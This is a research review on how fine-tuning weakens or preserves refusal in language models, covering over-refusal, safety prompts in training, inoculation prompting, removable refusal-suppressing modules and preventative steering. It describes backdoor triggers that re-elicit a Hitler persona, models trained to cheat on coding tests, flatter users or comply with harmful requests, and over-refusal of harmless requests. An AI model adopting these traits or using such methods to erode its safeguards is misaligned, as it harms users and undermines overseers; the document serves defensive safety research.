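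Training Llama-3-8B-Instruct on only the hardest harmful requests cut its compliance with disguised harmful requests from 11.5 to 2.1 per cent. When harmless requests were placed between the harmful ones, compliance was 5.1 per cent. Across both models and two ways of choosing the harmful requests, adding harmless requests raised compliance by 2 to 6 percentage points, but it always stayed below its starting level. Adding them also reduced Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusals of harmless requests that look harmful from 83.8 to 49.0 per cent.

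In *Just Enough Shifts*, Dabas, Chen and colleagues (2025) used standard fine-tuning to train the older Llama-2-7b-chat on a mix of harmful, ordinary and wrongly refused requests. The model then answered 81.3 per cent of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, up from 61.5 per cent, while its refusal rate on harmful requests barely fell, from 99.6 to 99.0 per cent.

Training the activations instead of the answers worked better still. This method moves the activations for each harmless request away from the refusal direction, in proportion to how strongly they point along it, and moves those for harmful requests further towards it. The model then answered 90.7 per cent of the look-alikes and again refused 99.0 per cent of harmful requests. Moving the activations for every request by the same amount instead made the model produce nonsense.

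### What could explain the conflict

The studies differ in several ways at once.

| Study | Starting model | Answers to the harmless requests | Rest of the training data | Refusal of harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Already refuses | Ordinary | Nothing in the main experiment | Large loss |
| Zhang and colleagues | Base model | Discuss safe and unsafe readings | General examples, about 90% | Kept or improved |
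| Wu and colleagues | Already refuses | Ordinary | A safety data set | Mostly above the starting model |
| Gupta and colleagues | Already refuses | The model's own | Harmful requests with safe replies, 50% | Above the starting model |
| Dabas and colleagues | Already refuses | Written by GPT-4o | Harmful and ordinary requests | Nearly unchanged |

The starting model may explain the result in *FalseReject*, since a base model has no refusal to lose, but the other three studies used models that already refused. Though reasoning in the answers made a great difference in *FalseReject*, it can't be the whole explanation either, because Gupta and colleagues trained a model on its own ordinary answers and it lost little of its refusal.

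The three studies that started from refusing models all included harmful requests in the same training run, but Wang and colleagues did not. This difference is the most plausible explanation, because a model trained only on harmless requests can fit them by refusing less in general. When the data also includes harmful requests with safe replies as targets, refusing less in general creates new errors on those requests, so the model has to tell the two kinds apart.

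Dilution with other data could explain part of the difference. Wrongly refused requests made up about 10 per cent of the data in *FalseReject* and half of it in the mixtures of Gupta and colleagues. At those shares, Wang and colleagues found attack success rates of only 11 and 15 per cent, even with no refusals in the mix. The lower share of these requests may therefore explain some of the protection that Gupta and colleagues attribute to their design. But the effect of dilution depends on which data is added, as the runs with added mathematics showed.

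Wu and colleagues also used a learning rate one fifth of that in Wang and colleagues' main experiments, which limits how far the weights move. But Dabas and colleagues used a rate ten times higher for their ordinary fine-tuning with almost no loss of safety, so a low rate was not essential for preserving it.

The requests themselves could also matter. Those used to reduce over-refusal may share recognisable features, such as a role-play opening, that the model could use as a shortcut. None of these studies tested for this. The simplest way to settle the matter would be to take a model that already refuses and train it on the same wrongly refused requests twice, once with refusals of harmful requests in the data and once without. None of the studies did this, but adding a few hundred refusals of harmful requests to the data of Wang and colleagues would allow the comparison.

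### When the target confirms refusal

The engaged and confirmed condition tests whether activating refusal is enough to make it fragile, but Wang and colleagues left it unresolved. Gupta and colleagues came closer to a fair test in the runs that used only harmful requests. In those runs, they trained the model on its own safe replies, which vary much more than a stock refusal.

Gupta and colleagues sampled 64 replies to each harmful request and kept the requests that drew both safe and harmful replies. The 8-billion-weight model had given at most three harmful replies to each of about three eighths of the kept requests. When they trained it on a random half of all the kept requests, its compliance with disguised harmful requests fell from 11.5 to 3.1 per cent. Refusal was already active almost every time on many of these requests, the training target was also refusal, and refusal became stronger.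 This is good evidence against the idea that being active during training is enough to make refusal fragile. The training also raised the model's refusal rate on plain harmless requests from 4.5 to 35.7 per cent.

Developers use the same principle when they mix safety demonstrations (harmful requests paired with refusals) into the training data for another task. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* cites a 2023 finding by Bianchi and colleagues that making about 5 per cent of the data safety demonstrations is often enough for a model to respond safely to about 95 per cent of harmful prompts. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025), adding 150 randomly chosen safety demonstrations lowered a harmfulness score from 2.37 to 1.48. When the researchers chose refusals that covered different kinds of harm, the score fell to 1.19.

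More recent results show that the choice of safety examples matters a great deal. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (*DataRx*, 2026) trained three models on seven tasks, including mathematics, medical questions, translation and programming. For every hundred task examples, they added one safety example from two public collections, Aegis and BeaverTails. The table gives attack success rates averaged over the seven tasks and three sets of harmful requests.

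| Safety examples added | Llama3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 19.1% | 78.8% |
| Aegis, random | 7.5% | 13.8% | 37.8% |
| Aegis, selected | 4.3% | 4.6% | 30.0% |
| BeaverTails, random | 59.2% | 50.1% | 88.3% |
| BeaverTails, selected | 13.7% | 12.3% | 62.4% |

To select examples, they measured how much more strongly the model's activations pointed to refusal when it read the reference answer than when it read its own. They picked the examples with the largest gap, which in effect selects for mismatch between the two answers. In a simpler comparison, they gave every harmful request the same stock refusal as its target. Training on requests that the model had been answering protected all three models better than training on requests it already refused. Training therefore seems to change a model's safety behaviour most when the target differs from what the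 model would have done, whether the target is a refusal that strengthens safety or a helpful answer that weakens it.

Adding random examples from BeaverTails gave worse results than adding no safety data. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to noisy data, and some of the answers may not have been refusals. Their method selects only from harmful requests that were refused, so part of its advantage could come from that filter. Another method in their comparison also selects refusals first, then balances them across types of harm. It brought the rate for Llama3-8B down from 59.2 to 27.9 per cent, so filtering appears to explain much of the improvement. But the rate was only 20.2 per cent without any safety data, and it is unclear why adding apparent refusals would raise it.

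The averages also include tasks where demonstrations hardly help. When Mistral-7B was trained on programming, random examples from Aegis lowered the attack success rate only from 81.9 to 80.7 per cent. On a common-sense reasoning task, they lowered it from 77.1 to 15.7 per cent. Perhaps a model can learn to refuse in one format and comply in another. In further runs on mathematics, increasing the share of safety examples sometimes raised the attack success rate again, and better safety generally came with more over-refusal.

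In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) attribute over-refusal to the model learning to associate refusal with harmless cues in harmful training requests. They report a better balance between safety and helpfulness when safety training accounts for these cues.

In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) changed the replies instead. They trained base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples from Bianchi and colleagues. With the usual replies, which open with a stock refusal and then give reasons, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 2 per cent of harmful requests on each of two tests, but it answered only 39 and 41 per cent of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. Deleting the stock refusal and keeping the reasons raised the share of harmless requests answered to 71 and 60 per cent, while compliance with harmful requests was 2 and 6 per cent. When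 the reasons named the specific act requested, the model answered 80 and 72 per cent of the harmless requests and complied with 4 and 5 per cent of the harmful ones.

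## Safety prompts and misbehaviour prompts during training

Changing the training requests changes their content as well as how strongly they provoke refusal. Researchers can avoid this by keeping the training examples the same and changing only the prompt around them. Developers often use a safety prompt, a standing instruction to avoid harmful content. If activating refusal makes it easier to overwrite, a model should lose more of its refusal behaviour when trained with the safety prompt than without it.

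In *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-2-7b-chat on school mathematics problems, with three random seeds for each condition. One condition put Meta's recommended safety prompt for Llama 2 before every problem, and another used no safety prompt. They tested the models on DirectHarm4, a set of 400 plain requests for malware, illegal drugs, phishing messages and disinformation. They counted a reply as a successful attack only if GPT-4 gave it the worst of five grades for harmfulness.

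When tested with the safety prompt, the original model had an attack success rate of zero. Training raised this rate to 18.08 per cent if the prompt was used during training, but only to 1.08 per cent if it was not. Lyu and colleagues therefore recommend leaving the safety prompt out of training and adding it when people use the model. The model does slightly worse in mathematics with this method, solving 30.0 per cent of test problems instead of 33.5 per cent.

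### Matching contexts

The results from tests without the safety prompt don't support the interpretation that the prompt made refusal easier to overwrite by activating it during training.

| | Tested without the safety prompt | Tested with the safety prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2.75% | 0.00% |
| Trained without the safety prompt | 11.00% | 1.08% |
| Trained with the safety prompt | 6.83% | 18.08% |

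When tested without the safety prompt, the model trained with it was safer than the model trained without it. The standard deviation across seeds was below one percentage point for both figures, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. If the prompt had made refusal in general easier to overwrite, the model trained with it should have been less safe in both columns.

Each model was least safe in the context it was trained in. The attack success rate averages 14.5 per cent in the two conditions where the training and test contexts match, and 4.0 per cent in the two where they differ. During training the model learns to answer every question in a certain format, and this habit seems to carry over to harmful requests mainly when they are in the same format.

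Averaged over both tests, the rate is 12.5 per cent after training with the safety prompt and 6.0 per cent after training without it. Matching doesn't explain this difference of about 6 points, which is smaller than the 11 points associated with matching. Exposure could explain it, but so could the model's lower initial accuracy on the mathematics with the safety prompt. Before fine-tuning, the model solved 20.3 per cent of the problems without the prompt and only 6.5 per cent with it, so training had more to correct when the prompt was present. Larger corrections may have moved the weights further, whether or not the model's early failures were related to refusal.

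Lyu and colleagues found the same crossed pattern with the Alpaca prompt, which doesn't mention safety and contains only an instruction to write a response that completes the request. When they tested with the prompt, the attack success rate was 46.42 per cent for the model trained with it and 20.50 per cent for the model trained without it. When they tested without the prompt, the order reversed, with 8.08 per cent for the model trained with it and 11.00 per cent for the other. A prompt can therefore make the damage depend on context without activating anything to do with safety.

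### Other safety prompts and models

Lyu and colleagues repeated the comparison with other models, training data and safety prompts. The table gives attack success rates on DirectHarm4. "With" and "without" refer to the safety prompt.

| Model, training data and safety prompt | Test without, trained without | Test without, trained with | Test with, trained without | Test with, trained with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
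| Llama 2, mathematics, Meta's prompt | 11.0% | 6.8% | 1.1% | 18.1% |
| Llama 2, mathematics, Self-Reminder | 11.0% | 12.4% | 0.2% | 21.5% |
| Llama 2, mathematics, In-context Defense | 11.0% | 19.2% | 0.4% | 27.6% |
| Llama 2, medical advice, Meta's prompt | 3.1% | 1.8% | 1.5% | 3.8% |
| Llama 2, general reasoning, Meta's prompt | 36.3% | 18.5% | 2.5% | 21.5% |
| Mistral 7B, mathematics, Meta's prompt | 77.3% | 74.0% | 19.0% | 48.0% |
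| GPT-3.5 Turbo, mathematics, Meta's prompt | 22.8% | 36.3% | 4.5% | 27.0% |

In every row, adding a safety prompt at test time protected better when training had not included it, so the practical advice holds throughout. When the test had no safety prompt, training with one gave a lower rate in four rows and a higher rate in three. Neither explanation fits all seven rows, since exposure predicts a higher rate in each and matching predicts a lower one.

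The rise with In-context Defense is the study's strongest evidence for exposure. This prompt puts a request for bomb-making instructions and a refusal before each mathematics problem, so it brings refusal into the training input more directly than a general instruction to be safe. After training with it, the model was less safe even when tested without it. The difference for Self-Reminder, which adds safety instructions before and after the question, is well within the variation between seeds. The result for GPT-3.5 Turbo was also contrary to matching by a wide margin, but only the three rows for Llama 2 on mathematics combine several training runs.

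Another result against pure matching comes from 100 requests that begin like a mathematics problem and end by asking for something harmful. When tested without the safety prompt, the model trained with Meta's prompt complied with 32 per cent of these requests, and the model trained without it complied with 22 per cent. This was also a single run.

A better control would be a neutral prompt that resembles the safety prompt in length and layout and lowers the model's initial mathematics score by the same amount. Researchers would train one model with each prompt, then test both in a context that resembles neither prompt. Exposure predicts that the model trained with the safety prompt would be less safe there, while matching predicts no difference. Researchers would also need to measure activity along the refusal direction during training, since a safety prompt may barely activate it when the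 question is about arithmetic.

The Alpaca prompt already provides a rough version of this control. In the plain test, the model trained with the Alpaca prompt had a rate of 8.08 per cent, and the model trained with Meta's safety prompt had a rate of 6.83 per cent. The safety prompt did no extra damage, even though its layout is closer than the Alpaca prompt's to that of the plain test, which should have helped the damage carry over. This result favours matching as the explanation for Meta's prompt, but it does not explain the rise with In-context Defense.

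### Chat formatting in newer models

Nobody appears to have published a close replication of the safety-prompt experiment on current models. The nearest later work, *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues, 2026), varied the chat markers, the special tokens that separate the user's turn from the model's. It used small models from the Llama 3.2, Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. Each learned from 15,000 everyday instructions and answers and, through distillation, from the probabilities that a larger model assigned to the words of the answers.

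When tested with the chat markers, Gemma complied with 51.4 per cent of one set of harmful requests after training with the markers and 19.2 per cent after training without them, compared with 16.0 per cent before training. A match between the training and test formats would explain this difference, but it would also predict the reverse order when the test leaves out the markers. The order did not reverse, as the model trained with the markers complied with 71.5 per cent and the model trained without them with 41.0 per cent. Results were mixed across three models and two sets of harmful requests. In the six comparisons tested without the markers, training with them led to clearly more compliance in three, clearly less in two and about the same in one.

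Budathoki and colleagues suggest that chat markers are closely tied to refusal because developers teach models to refuse in this format, and that training on harmless answers in the same format weakens the connection. This explanation is close to the exposure account. They also found that the refusal direction after training had a cosine similarity with the original of 0.53 to 0.75 when the training used the markers, and 0.97 to 0.99 when it didn't. But they measured this with the markers in the input, where matching also predicts a larger change from training with the markers.

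The role of the format is less clear than these results suggest. When Gemma trained with chat markers but the larger model computed its probabilities without them, compliance was only 18.3 per cent, so the large loss of safety in distillation required the markers for both models. In ordinary fine-tuning, which involves no larger model, the markers made the trained model less safe in five of six comparisons. Matching contexts therefore explains the original result with Meta's prompt well, but it is not a general rule for how a training format affects safety.

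### Prompts that ask for the unwanted behaviour

A safety prompt asks for good behaviour during training. An inoculation prompt asks for the behaviour the developer does not want the model to learn, and the developer removes the prompt after training. Two teams tested inoculation prompts separately and published the idea under the same name in October 2025.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics problems with half the answers in Spanish and half in French. Afterwards, the model answered ordinary questions in Spanish about 60 per cent of the time and in French about 40 per cent. They then repeated the training with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" added to the Spanish half only. When tested without that instruction, the new model never answered in Spanish.

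In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues tested which prompts work best. In one experiment they trained Llama 3 8B Instruct to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4. In the training data, reviews that mentioned the restaurant's ambience always had a rating of 3 or 4, and the others had 0, 1 or 2. The test data reversed this, so a model that had learned to rely on ambience would do badly. Telling the model during training, but not at test time, to rate reviews about ambience higher recovered most of the accuracy lost to the misleading data. Instructions that mentioned food or shoe size instead were much less effective.

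They also measured how strongly each instruction produced the unwanted behaviour before training. Across the instructions, this strength correlated at 0.90 with how well the instruction protected the model. In three other experiments, on cheating at coding tests, flattering the user and writing abusive replies, the correlations were 0.57, 0.57 and 0.69.

Wichers and colleagues compared their method with Lyu and colleagues' earlier advice to train without a safety prompt and add one at test time. In the coding experiment with Qwen 2 7B, every inoculation prompt did better than this approach. This does not show that the advice fails for its original purpose, because Wichers and colleagues trained on examples of the bad behaviour, whereas Lyu and colleagues trained on correct mathematics.

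### Less pressure to change or a hidden trigger

Tan and colleagues explain the effect by arguing that the prompt reduces the pressure on the model to change. If the prompt already makes the model likely to answer in Spanish, the error on a Spanish answer is small, and training does little to make the model answer in Spanish more generally. In the terms used for refusal, the prompt reduces the mismatch. The unwanted trait is active throughout training and the target answers display it, yet the model shows less of it afterwards. This fits the view that mismatch, rather than activity, drives the change.

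A member of one of the projects proposed a stronger version of this idea in the discussion of the online post *Inoculation prompting*. They suggested that the prompt makes the model behave worse than the training data, so training no longer reinforces a tendency to cheat. The error behind the gradient update could even change sign, because the training data would show milder behaviour than the prompted model was going to produce.

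The rival explanation is that the model learns the trait but ties it to the prompt, so the trait doesn't appear in an ordinary test without that prompt. This is the matching explanation again, and it would apply to any distinctive prompt, regardless of its content.

The content of the prompt matters. Tan and colleagues tested this on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow fault, such as insecure code, starts to behave badly in unrelated conversations. Describing the fault in the prompt greatly reduced the wider misbehaviour. A meaningless string did not, nor did a similarly worded prompt that left out the fault. If the prompt acted only as a trigger, all three should have worked, because each was present throughout training and absent at the test.

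Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, examined seven experimental set-ups and found that even a fixed, arbitrary training prompt can sometimes keep a learned trait from appearing when the prompt is absent. Inoculation prompts also suppressed some traits that the researchers wanted to keep. Training with many rewordings of the inoculation prompt could restore the wanted trait, but often restored some of the unwanted one too. Riché and Warncke conclude that the change of context between training and test can account for part of the reported benefit of inoculation prompting.

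The coding experiment with Qwen 2 7B also fits poorly with the simplest version of the reduced-pressure explanation. None of the inoculation prompts made the model cheat before training, so they can't have made the cheating answers much less surprising at the start. Training with them still reduced cheating afterwards, and unrelated prompts worked much less well. Perhaps the model learned to follow the instruction early in training, and the instruction reduced the pressure only after that.

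### Triggers that nobody intended

If an inoculated model has tied the trait to its training prompt, a prompt with the right wording should bring the trait back. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, mixed with about 3,000 harmless examples, and only the 90 used an unusual answer format. When the test question asked for that format, models trained without inoculation gave their name as Hitler 31 per cent of the time.

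The inoculation prompt was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". It failed in one of ten training runs, and the analysis covers only the other nine. In those, the models gave the name nearly every time when the prompt was present and almost never when it was absent. The response with the prompt was stronger than the one ordinary training produced, which should not have happened if the prompt had simply removed the pressure to learn the persona. The models had instead learned the persona and connected it to the prompt.

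Prompts that didn't ask for the persona could also bring it back. "When roleplaying, be funny!" had no effect on some of the models but produced the name up to 90 per cent of the time in others. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters sometimes triggered the persona. A different inoculation prompt suppressed the persona in every run, and only prompts very close to it brought the persona back. The strength of these unintended backdoors therefore depends heavily on the wording and on chance.

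The two explanations may describe parts of the same process, in which the prompt removes some of the mismatch and what the model still has to learn becomes tied to the prompt. Dubiński and colleagues tested something close to this by training GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, using an inoculation prompt that asked for wrong answers. In one condition, GPT-4.1 had written the training answers itself under that prompt, so it should already have been more likely to produce them. In the other, a different model had written them. When GPT-4.1 was tested with the inoculation prompt, 11.6 per cent of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned after training on its own answers, compared with 21.6 per cent after training on the other model's.

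Tests on two further models used five sets of answers that differed in how improbable they were under the model. The more improbable the answers, the more misalignment the prompt could trigger afterwards. This supports the idea that mismatch plays a role, though training one of these models, Qwen3-32B, on its own answers did not reliably help.

Similarity in activations is a better guide than similar wording to which prompts will act as triggers. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on five sets of harmful advice, with a prompt that called it a malicious, evil assistant. The models gave misaligned answers 1.2 per cent of the time with no prompt and 48.1 per cent with the inoculation prompt, though that prompt itself openly asks for malice. Kwon and colleagues then tried many other prompts and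 compared the activations each one produced with the average activations during training. This similarity had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the rate of misaligned answers, compared with 0.67 for similarity between the texts. When the suppressed trait was writing in capital letters, the correlations were 0.90 for activations and −0.24 for text.

These correlations don't prove that similar activations cause the trait to return, but they suggest a better way to define matching contexts. Although a safety prompt and a plain prompt are worded very differently, how differently the model represents them may be what matters. Kwon and colleagues studied only inoculation. Taking the same measurement on models trained with safety prompts could show whether it also predicts where refusal fails.

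Inoculation can also affect refusal. Wichers and colleagues trained models on coding answers that cheated, with and without an inoculation prompt. Qwen 2.5 7B complied with more harmful requests when trained with the prompt, while two other models complied with slightly fewer. A prompt that protects against one unwanted trait may therefore make a model more willing to follow bad instructions in general.

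### Inoculation adapters

Researchers can replace the prompt with an adapter that already has the unwanted trait, attached only while a second adapter learns the task. This adds no words that users could later repeat by accident.

In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested this in nine set-ups with five model families. Adapters did especially well where a prompt could not produce the unwanted trait. In one case, the training answers were in French, encoded with a letter-shifting cipher that the model could not use on request. The researchers wanted the model to learn to answer in French but not to learn the cipher. An inoculation prompt did not stop it from learning the cipher, but a model trained with an inoculation adapter learned to answer in French without reliably learning the cipher.

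The controls support the reduced-pressure explanation. An adapter with random weights of the same overall size gave about the same result as ordinary fine-tuning. An adapter trained on an unrelated trait helped somewhat, which may be a context effect like that of an irrelevant prompt. The inoculation adapter, which was trained on the unwanted trait, helped most. Attaching it also lowered the loss at the start of task training, as expected if it already accounts for part of the data.

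In three set-ups where inoculation prompts had left backdoors, Riché and colleagues tried prompts that negated the inoculation prompt, copied its structure, shared its keywords or mentioned the subject of the training data. They found no new backdoors with the basic adapter. They also ran an automated search in which another model held long conversations with each trained model to find prompts that produced harmful answers. This search found no backdoors beyond those already in the original model.

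Models trained with the basic adapter kept less of the wanted trait than models trained with an inoculation prompt. Versions that learn when to weaken the adapter kept more of the trait, but some of the backdoors returned. The confidence intervals on the averages are wide, so it is uncertain how much better adapters are overall.

The second adapter may have learned some of the trait despite the lack of backdoors. Riché and colleagues suggest that anything it does learn may build on the inoculation adapter and stop working once that adapter is removed. The trait would then still depend on its training context, but that context would include weights that no user's prompt can restore.

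## Switching refusal off while the model trains

If training damages refusal because the target answers contradict it, suppressing refusal during training and restoring it afterwards should protect it. Inoculation prompts use the same idea against unwanted traits in general, and other researchers have applied it to refusal.

### The first removable module

In *Making Harmful Behaviors Unlearnable for Large Language Models*, Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023) added a small module of extra weights to Llama2-7B-Chat that made the model comply with harmful requests. They kept the module frozen while training the model's own weights on harmful examples, then removed it. They argued that if the module already brings the model's prediction close to the target, the gradient is small and the model has little left to learn from the example.

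Ordinary training on 1,000 harmful examples raised the share of replies given the worst harmfulness grade from 0 to 55 per cent, averaged over three sets of requests. With the module in place during training, the share stayed at 0 per cent. The module also protected the model from ten examples that contained nothing openly harmful but taught it to be an "absolutely obedient agent". Ordinary training on those ten raised the share to 60 per cent. With the module, the model began to call itself by the agent's name but still refused harmful requests.

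The model could still learn other material with the module. When Zhou and colleagues mixed the harmful examples with questions about 100 invented people, it learned every profile in the required format. The share of worst grades was still 0 per cent, compared with 54 per cent without the module.

The protection weakened at five times the usual learning rate, though the model remained much less harmful than after ordinary training. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the module no longer suited the weights because they had changed so much.

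### The safety gradient score

Zhou and colleagues inferred the small gradient from the model's behaviour, whereas Ham, Jang and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Jailbreak to Protect*. Their method is meant for companies that train a model on data their customers upload, without knowing whether the data contain harmful examples. The company attaches the removable module to the model during training, and only a separate adapter learns from the customer's data. The company then removes the module before anyone uses the trained model.

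Their safety gradient score compares the gradient from the training data with a safety direction. Unlike the refusal direction, this is a direction in the model's weights, taken from the change that safety training makes to them. For layer $l$ and $N$ examples, the score is

$$S^l = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{g_i^l \cdot v^l}{\lVert v^l\rVert},$$

where $g_i^l$ is the gradient for example $i$ and $v^l$ is the safety direction. Ham and colleagues interpret a negative score as training that weakens safety and a positive score as training that strengthens it.

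The score for Llama3-8B-Instruct was negative on both 1,000 harmful examples and 1,000 school mathematics problems. Suppressing refusal brought both scores close to zero. The gradients from the mathematics problems stayed about as large as before in the later layers and pointed in nearly the same direction, so the model could still learn mathematics.

The results for harmful examples fit gradient theory. The mathematics result is more surprising, because a mathematics problem leaves refusal dormant and its solution should hardly conflict with what the model already does. But even a model that is about to answer gives refusal some small probability, and training reduces it a little further. In the small worked example, temporarily adding −6 would cut the error on a dormant input from 0.119 to about 0.0003. Suppressing refusal during training could therefore protect it even from data that never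 trigger a refusal.

Results from the trained models are consistent with this. After the model had ordinary training on mathematics alone, an automatic classifier judged 32.6 per cent of its replies to harmful requests to be harmful. With the module attached during training, the figure was 17.8 per cent, slightly below the 19.2 per cent measured before fine-tuning.

Ham and colleagues computed the score before the first training step, so it can't show whether training later moves the model towards the safety direction. They also reported it only for layers 0 to 15, where the contrast was clearest. Two other defences had negative scores on both kinds of data but still reduced harmful outputs substantially, so a negative starting score does not determine how safe the model will be after training.

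### Training on partly harmful data

In the main test, the customer's data consisted of 100 harmful requests with harmful answers and 900 mathematics problems. After ordinary training, 75.2 per cent of the model's replies to harmful requests were harmful, compared with 18.0 per cent after training with the temporary module alone. The module kept the model about as safe as it had been before fine-tuning.

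Accuracy on mathematics was also higher, at 75.4 per cent with the module and 68.4 per cent without it. If the module had protected refusal by slowing all learning, accuracy should have fallen. Ham and colleagues attribute the gain to less conflict between the updates that weaken safety and those that teach the task.

The full method adds a second adapter that strengthens refusal. The provider merges this adapter into the model after training. The table shows the percentage of harmful outputs for different amounts of harmful data, averaged over three training runs. The third column shows results for a common alternative, in which the provider adds 100 safety examples to the customer's data.

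| Harmful share of the data | Ordinary training | Safety examples added | Module of Zhou and colleagues | Full method of Ham and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.0% | 7.9% | 24.3% | 8.7% |
| 10% | 75.2% | 19.6% | 22.1% | 8.1% |
| 30% | 79.1% | 50.5% | 22.8% | 8.7% |
| 50% | 80.7% | 66.3% | 25.3% | 8.2% |
| 100% | 81.0% | 74.0% | 23.9% | 8.8% |

Safety examples work well when the customer's data are harmless, but they lose most of their effect as the harmful share grows. They train the model to refuse but don't stop harmful examples from training it to comply, so enough harmful examples can outweigh them. With either module, the harmful share makes almost no difference. The mismatch explanation predicts this, because extra harmful examples add little if each one produces only a small error.

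The last column overstates the effect of suppression, because the second adapter restores refusal by itself. When Ham and colleagues merged it into a model that had trained without the module, harmful outputs fell from 75.2 to 9.6 per cent. After training on mathematics alone, models with the second adapter produced 3.8 per cent harmful outputs without the module and 4.3 per cent with it. The best evidence that suppression itself protects refusal is therefore the comparison without the second adapter, where harmful outputs were 75.2 per cent without the module and 18.0 per cent with it.

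Ham and colleagues tested their module without the second adapter only on Llama3-8B-Instruct, but their tests of Zhou and colleagues' module show that the effect occurs in other models too. When one tenth of the data was harmful, that module cut harmful outputs from 59.1 to 6.5 per cent for Gemma2-9B and from 72.2 to 16.9 per cent for Qwen3-4B.

Penalising changes to the model's internal representations, instead of suppressing refusal, left 17.2 per cent of Llama3-8B's outputs harmful, about the same as with the temporary module. But it had almost no effect on Qwen3-4B, which still gave harmful outputs 71.0 per cent of the time.

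All the models had between 4 and 13 billion weights, so these experiments don't show whether the method works on the much larger models that leading companies sell. Ham and colleagues warn that it may work less well on models whose refusal is harder to suppress, but they did test two versions of Llama3-8B with strengthened refusal. After ordinary training, each gave 74.0 per cent harmful outputs, compared with 3.1 and 3.5 per cent after the full method. The module is also dangerous if it leaks, so they advise providers to keep it under strict control.

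### Weaker suppression

If suppression protects refusal by removing the mismatch, a module that suppresses refusal only slightly should protect it less. Ham and colleagues varied the module's strength in the full method. The first column shows how often the model gave harmful outputs while the module was attached, before any training on customer data.

| Harmful outputs with the module attached | Harmful outputs of the final model |
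|---|---|
| 23.8% | 20.8% |
| 84.1% | 11.0% |
| 89.0% | 10.3% |
| 86.8% | 9.2% |
| 88.2% | 8.4% |

The weakest module hardly suppressed refusal, since the unmodified model already gave harmful outputs 19.2 per cent of the time. The final model gave harmful outputs 20.8 per cent of the time when trained with this module, compared with 8.4 per cent when trained with the module used in the main tests.

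Part of this difference could come from the second adapter, because Ham and colleagues weakened it at the same time as the module. Another of their tests suggests that this isn't the main reason. When they merged a full-strength second adapter in the same way but used no module during training, the result was 21.8 per cent, no better than with a weakened adapter and very little suppression.

Most of the improvement comes between the first and second rows of the table. From the second row on, suppression is strong but doesn't rise steadily, so the smaller gains in the lower rows may well come from the second adapter. The results support a difference between weak and strong suppression, but they provide little evidence about the strengths in between.

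A result from Riché and colleagues fits the same pattern. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on answers that were in capital letters and contained hate speech, hoping that it would learn only the capitals. An inoculation prompt that asked for hate speech didn't stop the model from learning it, because the model refused and its own responses still differed from the training answers. The model learned much less hate speech when they attached an inoculation adapter, which could produce hate speech despite the model's refusal.

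### Preventative steering

A developer can also change the model's activations during training instead of adding weights. In 2025 Chen, Arditi and colleagues proposed preventative steering, which adds a direction for an unwanted trait to the activations while the model trains. They called such a direction a persona vector. It is the difference between the model's average activations when it shows the trait and when it shows the opposite. If $h$ is the activation at a chosen layer, $v$ the persona vector and $\epsilon$ the strength of the steering, the model trains with

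$$\tilde{h} = h + \epsilon v$$

and runs without the added term afterwards.

Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering*, used the method while teaching Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 1,000 facts about events after its original training. Ordinary training raised its accuracy on these facts from about 6 to 93 per cent, but the model also made up more answers to other questions. Steering along a hallucination vector during training kept hallucination at its original level, and accuracy on the new facts still reached 79 per cent. Subtracting the vector after training reduced hallucination to the same level, but accuracy fell to 37 per cent.

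Their second experiment gives better evidence about the mechanism. They trained the model on answers it had written itself, which gave it almost nothing new to learn. With steering, its scores for sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user too readily) and hallucination fell from their starting levels to about zero. If steering had only removed the pressure to learn the traits, the scores should have stayed where they were. Steering presumably inclined the model to show more of each trait than its earlier answers did, so training on those answers reduced the trait.

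Grant, Gillioz and colleagues (2026), in *Shifting the Gradient*, found direct evidence of such a reversal. They trained the same model on answers from an "evil" persona and measured the direction in which the training error pushed its activations. The measure was the cosine

$$C = \cos\left(-\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial h},\, v\right),$$

which is positive when training pushes the activations towards the trait. It was positive in ordinary training, close to zero with inoculation prompts and negative with preventative steering.

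Inoculation prompts also lowered the loss on the training answers, which is expected if they reduce the mismatch. Preventative steering could raise the loss at the strengths that gave protection. This is still consistent with the aim of making the training answers less surprising if the steering goes too far. A moderate amount of the vector brings the model's predictions closer to the answers, but more than that raises the loss again, and the gradient then pushes the model away from the trait.

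This difference is clearest in models that already have the trait. Grant and colleagues continued training a model they had already made strongly evil, using similar answers. Steering lowered its score for evil by 61.0 points out of 100 compared with ordinary continued training, while inoculation prompts lowered it by 0.7. So under steering the mismatch had changed direction rather than disappeared, and the trait weakened even though the vector kept it active throughout training.

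The reversed gradient only partly explains why steering protects the model. When Grant and colleagues forced the sign of this part of the gradient, the amount of the trait that the model learned changed in the predicted direction. Removing this part weakened the protection but did not eliminate it. The protection also depended on using the right vector, since steering with a random vector of the same length left 98 per cent of the trait in place.

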